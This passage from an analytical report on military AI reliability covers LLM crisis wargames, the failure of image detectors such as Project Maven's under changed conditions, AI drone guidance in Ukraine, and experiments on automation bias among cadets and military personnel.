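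The result shows that the small model was easy to steer. That is useful, but it also means that an officer who asks for bold options will probably get bolder ones. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, and a country that gave way to every demand would have a very low escalation score. Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, so the same percentages may not apply to a current one.

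### Is the more aggressive choice the worse one?

Escalation scores are easy to calculate but are an incomplete measure of reliability, because a threat can prevent a war and restraint can encourage an attacker. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every time, because its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. The game rewarded winning rather than avoiding nuclear war, so the score depends on what the designers chose to reward, and the losses don't prove that restraint is a mistake.

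Experienced officers also don't always favor caution. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear weapons. If researchers had scored a model by its agreement with the Joint Chiefs, they would have marked it down for recommending the blockade.

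The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game were also rested and safe. Frightened police officers shot more often at people who were surrendering. If fear affects military officers in the same way, officers under fire would be more aggressive than these 214 experts, and the gap between officers and the models might shrink or reverse. No one has tested this, and the newer studies by Payne, Jensen and Chupilkin have no human players.

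People are inconsistent too, but researchers can't easily measure by how much, because an officer who faces the same crisis 20 times will remember his earlier answers, whereas a model keeps no memory of them unless someone supplies it. League and Dawson point out that human players differ in background and day-to-day state, and that wargames push everyone towards action. When two human advisers disagree, others in the room can see it, but someone who asks a model only once sees one confident answer, with no sign that the next run might have produced the opposite.

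The hardest problem in judging crisis decisions, as with battle plans, is that there is no known right answer. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, add that governments pursue several aims at once, so even defining success is partly a political decision. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares models' actions with those of leaders in real territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. This can show whether a model acts as those leaders did, but not whether it acts well, because some of them chose badly.

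Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing foreign-policy work into smaller tasks that someone can check. Predicting the opponent's next action in Payne's games is one such task, because each prediction could soon be compared with what the opponent did. In games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. In one game with a deadline, Claude held a commanding lead with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude treated this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. An experienced officer might have made the same mistake. Researchers could measure how often officers do by having them play the same games and make the same forecasts.

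## How well does military AI work when the battlefield changes?

The planning and crisis tests used conditions fixed in advance. In war, conditions change as snow falls, units move to new terrain and the enemy adopts new methods. Software that did well under the old conditions may then do badly, sometimes while reporting the same confidence as before. Most of the public evidence concerns image detectors, whose errors are easier to count than those of a planning tool.

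### How a detector comes to fail

Engineers train an image detector on thousands of pictures in which people have labelled the objects. For each picture, the program calculates a score for every class, such as "launcher" or "truck". It compares the scores with the labels and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, it gives a class a high score when a picture contains the combinations of shape, shade and texture that appeared with that label in training.

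This procedure doesn't separate the features that make a vehicle a launcher from those that happened to appear with launchers in the pictures. If most of the launchers stood on pale sand and cast sharp shadows, sand and shadows may raise the score. Those cues may be missing in a snowy field, but a person who knows what a launcher is for can still look for the missile. Modern War Institute (2026) therefore says only that such algorithms can search more data than people can, though not necessarily more accurately, and that they help if the objects have definable signatures.

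Satellite images leave little room for error because the objects in them are so small. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* compares a traveller's face, which fills about 80% of an airport camera's picture, with an object of interest seen from space, which fills about 0.02%. In a million-pixel image, that is 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide. A net or a patch of snow can cover most of the object.

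The detector's confidence may not fall when the evidence does. Many classifiers turn their scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, which compares the classes only with one another. With two classes, the confidence that an object is a launcher is

e^(launcher score) ÷ (e^(launcher score) + e^(truck score)).

A clear picture of a launcher might score 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "truck", which gives about 95% confidence that it is a launcher. An unfamiliar object that resembles neither might score −2 and −5, which also gives about 95%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores, and that is 3 in both cases. Engineers can add a class for "something else" or a separate test for unfamiliar pictures, but these also depend on what they thought to include.

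An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles became much less accurate when its sensor data changed, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One. The program had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, but did badly on data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data. His figures come from a spoken summary of one test. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so the figures don't show which change reduced the program's accuracy.

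This kind of overconfidence defeats a common safeguard, which is to hide detections below a chosen confidence level. In 2018, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then deputy chief of Project Maven, told a conference covered by C4ISRNET about a control that lets analysts set this level. Some might want 80% or more, he said, while others might go down to 20% to see things they would otherwise miss. A cut-off of 80% would probably have let through most of the errors made by the Air Force's program.

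### Four causes that need different remedies

Failures that look alike on the screen can have different causes.

| Cause | What has gone wrong | Example | Would retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The scene differs from the training pictures | Tanks in snow | Yes, given new labelled pictures |
| Deliberate deception | The enemy hides real targets or displays false ones | Decoy rocket launchers | Until the enemy changes his methods |
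| Degraded sensor | The picture lacks the information | Sea spray on a lens | Only a little; a second sensor would do more |
| Stale data | A stored record is out of date | A building with a new use | No; someone must check the record |

Project Maven's algorithms repeatedly had to work in conditions that differed from their training data. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described the results to The Wire China in 2026. Once the algorithms worked reasonably well in the desert, the Americans used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had worked.

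An enemy who practises deception will look for the conditions in which a detector does worst, using camouflage to cause misses and decoys to cause false alarms. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, without a published test, but a company that builds such systems has little commercial reason to understate their performance. Matviyuk also said that automatic targeting works in large offensives, when targets are in the open. A test on uncovered vehicles could therefore be fair for a large offensive but badly misleading for a later phase in which vehicles are camouflaged.

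Manson says that some American drone boats have only one camera, so something as simple as a drop of sea spray on the lens can make the software lose its target. More training can't help the software find a ship that the camera didn't capture, but a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable.

Military AI can make mistakes when its data is out of date, even if every algorithm works as designed. The intelligence behind the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was reportedly years old. A system that detected buildings perfectly would still have found a building there, but that alone wouldn't have shown it was a school.

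### Maven's reported accuracy

The public figures for Maven's detectors come from different years, places and tests.

| Date | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Middle East, first week of combat trials | About 80% accurate |
| 2017–18 | Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
| Before the war in Ukraine | Philippines | 30% accurate or lower |
| Early 2022 | Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% |
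| 2024 | All conditions | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts |
| 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |

The first figure appears in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, and the second in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Both could be true of the same detector, though they seem to conflict. For example, if a detector finds 80 of 100 real targets, it has found 80% of them. If it also marks 100 things that aren't targets, 100 of its 180 marks, or 56%, are wrong.

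The same uncertainty affects the 2024 figures, which Military Times attributes to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published. "60% accuracy" could mean that Maven missed four tanks in ten or that four in ten of its boxes were wrong. Military Times also doesn't say what pictures the analysts saw or how long they had. Manson says that Maven's team struggled to compare algorithms with people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% therefore supports only the conclusion that analysts were more accurate than Maven on some set of images at the time. It doesn't measure how accurate analysts are when they are tired or when they face the bad weather that cut Maven's accuracy by half.

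Maven's defenders also argue that algorithms and analysts shouldn't be compared by their accuracy on the same pictures, because an algorithm can search far more ground than any team of analysts and pass on what it finds for checking. Even an inaccurate detector can be valuable in this role. Kraus recounts a live American raid in which an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Missing a gunman may get a soldier killed, so it is worth spending a few seconds checking each false detection, but this argument holds only when analysts have the time.

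These figures are now out of date, and officials have published little to replace them. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Maven's performance had improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gave no detection rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced Maven's computer-vision models. In a 2025 keynote, its head at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year, and that the best measure of the year was how quickly they reached a result (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). However, a model can become much faster without becoming more accurate. More usefully, he announced a scheme for accrediting models, which two had passed.

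Ogîgău-Neamțiu gives the highest recent figure, more than 90% in good conditions. This could be consistent with the older figures, because a detector that scored 90% in good conditions and 30% in bad ones would average 60% if half the pictures came from each.

### What an average conceals

An average test score depends on how many of the test cases are unfamiliar. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 50% of the time in new ones. If *s* is the share of cases in new conditions, its overall accuracy is

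(1 − *s*) × 95% + *s* × 50%.

| Share of cases in new conditions | Overall accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors that occur in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50 | 0 |
| One fifth | 86% | 140 | 100 |
| Three fifths | 68% | 320 | 300 |

A detection system that is 95% accurate in the desert and 50% accurate in snow can score 86% overall in a test if four fifths of the test cases come from the desert. A commander who sees only the overall score may expect the same error rate everywhere. If the unit moves north for the winter and snow makes up three fifths of its cases, overall accuracy drops to 68% even though the software is the same. Separate scores for each condition would have warned the commander, provided that the testers had thought to include snow.

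By the same calculation, if analysts were right 84% of the time in all conditions, this detector would beat them as long as fewer than about 24% of cases were new. But people also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. If analysts' accuracy fell from 84% to 70% in new cases, the detector would stay ahead until about 35% of cases were new. The crossover point depends on how much accuracy the detector and the analysts each lose in new cases, and nobody seems to have published that figure for analysts.

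### Guiding drones through jamming

In Ukraine, AI guidance works better than a human pilot in one common situation, when a drone loses its radio link. A pilot flies a small explosive drone by watching video from its camera. Near the front, enemy jamming can cut the link, leaving the pilot with no picture or control. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The software then tracks the marked shape and steers towards it, using only the drone's own camera. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes drones flying the last few hundred metres this way, and Euromaidan Press gives a range of 100 to 1,000 metres.

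The best-known estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, in her CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In a passage that Breaking Defense quoted in March 2025, she says that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need an average of about 6.7 drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it.

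The apparent gain depends on the baseline used for manually flown drones. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that their hit rate had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Against that baseline, Bondar's figure of 70–80% would be about a twofold improvement instead of a fivefold one. Both baselines may be right for different months, units and levels of jamming.

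Pilots' accounts support the claim that guidance helps, but they don't establish an exact rate. One pilot, who uses the name Mex, described hitting what seemed to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he says in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). The newsletter Trench Art reports that the technology spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

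Other users were less impressed. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. In March 2025, Euromaidan Press summarised a Forbes article that said human pilots were still better. It quoted the head of the drone maker Vyriy, who said machine vision was developing more slowly than his company had expected. The same article said Russia had apparently fixed similar problems with the lock-on function of its Lancet drones and used the function in about a third of Lancet attacks. Judgements from early 2025 may therefore already be out of date.

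Some failures of AI drones have little to do with AI, such as crashes that happen before the software has to judge a target. Ukrainian soldiers told Die Welt that in 2025 tests, many HX-2 drones from the German company Helsing crashed soon after take-off or weren't fit to fly, and that few hit their targets. Helsing rejected the reports, according to DW.

The guidance software also has a much narrower job than Maven's detectors. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, explains that a human operator still identifies the target and that people must modify or retrain the model for new or complex environments. Because the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, a hit rate of 75% is evidence about steering under jamming. If the pilot mistook an ambulance for an armoured car, accurate guidance would make hitting the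 ambulance more likely.

The United States has struggled to make drones find targets for themselves. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms so that drones could recognise Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but they arrived late and were difficult to fit to many types of drone. Manson says that automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful. Planners might accept errors at sea that they wouldn't accept in a city, arguing that civilian ships would have had time to leave the war zone. Changing where the drones fly could then reduce the harm from false alarms without any change to the algorithm.

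### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow. By his later account, the system gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. He had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

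The system was conventional software, but it failed much as a machine-learning detector does. According to the usual explanation, sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle, and the satellites registered it as the glare of rocket engines. The designers hadn't allowed for that combination of sun, cloud and orbit.

Petrov used knowledge that the software lacked to judge whether the reported attack made sense as something an enemy would do. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attacker who sent five would invite retaliation from all the surviving forces. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

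*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons are probably thinking of someone like Petrov. But Petrov said later that he had been far from certain, and he thought a colleague with more conventional military training might have reported an attack. The case became famous because he guessed right. If the launches had been real, the same distrust of the machine would have been a catastrophic mistake. His decision shows that a person can recognise an error nobody programmed for, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often people would.

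### How people cope with the unfamiliar

Soldiers also fall for deception. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys of rocket launchers and air-defence radars routinely trick Russian drone operators and artillery officers into wasting ammunition. It adds that machine vision has proved even easier to deceive, which favours human judgement over AI here, but it doesn't report how often either is fooled.

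Commanders can also suffer something like distribution shift, because their experience is a set of past cases. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli military intelligence could see Egyptian forces massing at the Suez Canal. Egypt had held large exercises there before, and that spring Israel had mobilised troops for an attack that never came. The intelligence chiefs also believed that Egypt wouldn't start a war until it had acquired better aircraft. They judged war unlikely almost until Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. They had interpreted the build-up using a rule that no longer held, and a warning model could make the same error.

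People may be better than AI at adapting once the battlefield has changed. Egyptian infantry with guided anti-tank missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks in the first days of the 1973 war. The surviving crews soon changed how they moved and fired, after seeing a few attacks and hearing one another's accounts. An AI detector usually needs many labelled pictures to adapt, and it can't change its own methods between engagements unless its engineers have built it to do so.

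Relying on one AI detector also removes the disagreement that can warn a commander of an error. Twenty analysts may disagree about an odd shape in the snow, but twenty screens running the same detector will all show the same result. Human staff can lose this protection too if they share a strong assumption, as in Israel.

Combat stress probably weakens people's ability to adapt, since hunger and fear can make it harder to abandon a first impression. No published experiment appears to have tested a detector, rested analysts and exhausted analysts on the same unfamiliar images. Maven's accuracy loss in snow is roughly known, but there is no comparable figure for the people it would replace or assist.

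### How quickly can retraining repair a detector?

Maven's developers planned early for retraining. Floyd said that when the first algorithm reached US Africa Command, staff retrained it six times in five days. If the algorithm mistook a palm tree for a person, for example, the analyst pressed an on-screen button labelled "train AI", and the system saved the video frames before and after the mistake. People relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the algorithm, and the team sent the new version back, sometimes in a day or less.

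By 2025, Whitworth was describing a system called GAMBLER that would let troops in the field train a model for their own needs within "hours or days, instead of months". Neither he nor Floyd said how accurate the retrained models were. Analysts press the button only when they notice an error, and they notice a palm tree the model has wrongly boxed far more easily than a hidden man it has missed, so the button probably corrects false alarms better than misses.

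The best evidence that retraining restores performance comes from Ukraine in 2022. The American team gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. Manson told Bateman that this happened overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores, which had dropped to 10–30%, started to rise again, but that it "took time". Both accounts can be true if each round of retraining took a night and recovery took many rounds. Russia invaded in late February, and Kraus writes that by May the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in one day. That number measures output, and no one has published the algorithms' final accuracy.

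Labelling is often the slowest part of retraining. Floyd praised the young airmen who labelled images while they waited for security clearances. Manson found that volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Wrong labels matter more when retraining is hurried, because there are fewer correct ones to outweigh them.

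A model retrained for snow may also get worse in the desert, so engineers must retest it in the old conditions. Floyd expected to have separate algorithms for different regions. GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* quotes Whitworth as saying that his agency had many models because it could tailor them to different situations. Someone must then choose the right model, and a unit that moves from a forest to a city may need to switch models during the battle.

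Manson worries most about the opening days of a war, when commanders most want speed and have the fewest pictures of the enemy's equipment in that war's conditions. Armies can prepare for this if they know whom they may fight and where. In 2023, the Americans began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and they later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says that after three years of collecting, accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be".

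## Do people follow bad machine advice or reject good advice?

How much a detector helps or harms depends on whether the analyst accepts its correct detections and rejects its false ones, such as those it makes in snow. Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public have found both automation bias (following bad machine advice) and algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice), sometimes in people doing similar tasks.

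Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as approving the software's box around what is clearly a water tanker, and errors of omission, such as missing a launcher because the software drew no box around it. Rejecting a correct box around a launcher partly under a net would be algorithm aversion.

People can follow wrong advice or reject correct advice without being biased. If a picture is too blurred to show what a vehicle is, it makes sense to accept a label from a system that is usually right, even if the label turns out to be wrong. Rejecting a correct detection is just as reasonable when the system has been wrong three times out of four. An experiment on bias therefore has to control both the quality of the advice and what people can see for themselves.

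### How an experiment separates the two

In the usual experiment, a participant looks at a picture and gives a first answer. The researchers then show advice that they know to be right or wrong, and the participant gives a final answer. If there are only two possible answers and the advice contradicts the first one, there are four possible outcomes: the participant follows right advice, rejects right advice, follows wrong advice, or rejects wrong advice.

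| First answer | Advice | Participant keeps the first answer | Participant switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Correct use |

When the advice agrees with the first answer, the final answer reveals little, because the participant would probably have given it anyway.

The method can't detect errors of omission, since participants can revise an answer only after receiving advice. It may also understate the machine's influence, because people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. With Maven, the analyst sees the yellow box before forming an opinion.

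### Why accurate systems can make people careless

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people who check a very accurate system seldom find errors. At 72 seconds per decision, the pace that Army leaders hope for with Maven, an analyst can find an error about every 12 minutes if the system is wrong 10% of the time. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the analyst can find one only about every two hours, and may well stop checking.

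The table shows what could happen if the analyst caught 60% of the less accurate system's errors but only 10% of the more accurate one's.

| Per 1,000 detections | Less accurate system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections in familiar conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong detections that the analyst approves | 40 | 9 |
| Wrong detections after conditions change | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong detections approved if the analyst checks no more than before | 120 | 270 |

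In familiar conditions, the more accurate system still gives the better result, even though the analyst misses nearly all of its errors. The analyst's lack of care becomes a problem only when the unit moves somewhere new and the system's accuracy falls, and by then the analyst has had months of evidence that checking is a waste of time.

Airports address a similar problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners regularly have something to find. A targeting staff could likewise insert detections it knows to be false, provided that the system removes them before anyone can fire.

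### An aircraft quiz in nine countries

The largest military experiment on the subject is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

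After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each participant judged ten more aircraft in 10 or 7 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, except in some rounds, when they received no advice and could not change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

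People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed it 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and also more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. They followed human advisers more than AI ones when the advisers were described as well tested, but followed AI advisers more when the advisers were described as still in testing.

Participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The best performers switched more often when the AI was described as tested (about 20% of cases) than when it was described as untested (16%). The worst performers switched about equally often for both.

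The best-known result is that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge with an index that combined a short quiz, familiarity with AI and experience of using it. The chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

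However, a higher switching rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. Someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, but raises the rate as much as someone who does the opposite. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

Horowitz and Kahn's appendix reports a more useful measure, the share of switches that led to the right answer. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people judge which advice to take. It could also mean that people who know more about AI are better at such puzzles.

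The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Most people in the survey therefore had little judgement of their own for the advice to override. A trained air defence operator would have more, so a later experiment with military cadets is more relevant.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the advice against the picture.

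| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted rates account for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. They are the more informative measure of automation bias, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. The cadets' 8.3% could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, and the public's 18.2% from 15% to 21%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

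Cadets also changed their answers less often overall than the public did. Kahn and colleagues' main comparison gives switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while their summary tables give 14% and 23%. They don't explain why the two sets of figures differ, but cadets switched much less often in both.

The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested. By the lower set of figures, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the testing descriptions as good calibration, since a well-tested system deserves more trust. But in this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to the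 quality of the advice, which the researchers had set at random. An army that teaches officers to rely on such descriptions must make sure the testing covered the conditions in which they will fight.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but the numbers don't clearly support this. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include nearly all rounds with advice, even those in which right advice confirmed a right first answer and the cadet had nothing to reject. If cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, and half of the advice was right, such rounds would account for more than 38 of the 44 percentage points. The true rate of algorithm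 aversion could therefore be much lower than the table suggests. Kahn and colleagues also note that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

### Did training make the difference?

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice simply because they were better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject the advice, but the public scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing. Some of what the study counts as automation bias in the public may therefore have been sensible deference to a system that had supposedly passed extensive tests. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five two-choice questions are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably didn't remove all of skill's effect.

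The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest. The experiment did not put anyone in either group in danger or deprive them of sleep.

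West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were also more sceptical. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, whereas the public clearly leaned the other way. The adjusted analysis doesn't support training as the cause of the difference in errors between cadets and the public, although the cadets' attitudes would fit that explanation. Neither AI background nor attitudes to AI significantly affected whether someone followed wrong advice. If lessons about AI had caused the difference, the people who knew most about it should have made fewer of these errors.

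Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove what caused the gap. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An army could test the effect of training by giving a randomly chosen half of a class an AI course and testing everyone on advice of known quality. It could give the other half extra practice in recognising aircraft, which might help more.

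### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Participants in the aircraft quiz only named aircraft, so their answers had no consequences even in the quiz's invented story. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and colleagues Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested decisions to attack. They built a close copy of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

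The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project in which participants were to assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. If people trusted machines too readily, they would approve more strikes when the intelligence came from AI.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias. The difference between the AI and human sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the full abstract, which adds that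 such explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

Shereshevsky's study is the most relevant evidence so far on the people who might approve a strike, because its participants served in a military and saw something like a real system. It also counters the claim that officers inevitably approve whatever the system recommends, which he notes legal scholars often repeat without evidence. He describes his result as one study with clear limitations.

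Approving fewer strikes based on AI intelligence than on human intelligence shows a preference for the human source, but it doesn't show that the refusals were mistakes. Suppose that a quarter of the proposed strikes from each source were unsound, and that participants approved 90% of those from human officers and 80% of those from AI. They would seem averse to AI, but they would still be approving too many strikes from both sources. Researchers would need cases with known right answers to determine whether participants trusted the AI too little or too much.

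Participants in an online experiment also know that researchers are studying their judgement, which gives them a reason to think carefully. But someone making the hundredth decision of a shift in a busy targeting cell may find it easiest to approve the next item on the list.

### Do explanations also make wrong advice more convincing?

If explanations make people more willing to accept AI advice, the effect on accuracy depends on which advice they start to accept. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not.

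| | Sound strikes approved | Unsound strikes approved | All strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 70 | 2 | 72 |

Both explanations raise the number of approvals from 54 to 72, but the persuasive one doubles the number of unsound strikes, while the other cuts it by two thirds. Measuring only approvals would make them look equally good at reducing algorithm aversion. The persuasive explanation adds 12 sound strikes and 6 unsound ones, so judged by harm alone, it is an improvement only if leaving a real target alone is more than half as bad as striking a wrong one.

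The published summaries of *Black Box Warfare* report more approval and more thoughtful evaluation when participants received an explanation, but they do not give the rates at which participants accepted wrong recommendations with and without one. More thoughtful evaluation would favour the last row of the table. The fact that the gap between AI and human sources disappeared fits either row.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of evidence from other fields, in which Romeo and Conti found that explanations can increase misplaced trust in machine advice when they are too simple or demand too much mental effort, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made people examine the advice and verify it independently.

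A useful explanation in targeting would therefore point to evidence that an officer can check. If the system shows that its newest report on a building is several years old, the officer can ask for a new picture. A fluent paragraph on why the building is probably a headquarters gives the officer nothing to check, and a language model can write one just as easily when the target is wrong.

Requiring people to check the machine's advice also takes time. If an officer has 72 seconds for each decision and the supporting documents take five minutes to read, they will mainly reassure the officer.

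### Advice about whether to kill

Other experiments on life-and-death decisions seem to contradict the Israeli result. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in simulated images that were hard to judge. A robot programmed to disagree at random then gave its opinion, and participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. Following random advice makes anyone who was doing better than chance less accurate.

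It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In another experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike. A friendly voice or face could therefore add to misplaced trust in a military assistant, though this effect was modest and much less important than the finding that people changed their minds at all.

Cadets in Australia hardly responded to AI advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner who protects a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. In 2024, each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by moving a crosshair over the person shown and clicking. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried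 labels like those of an object detector, some right and some wrong, and other clips had none.

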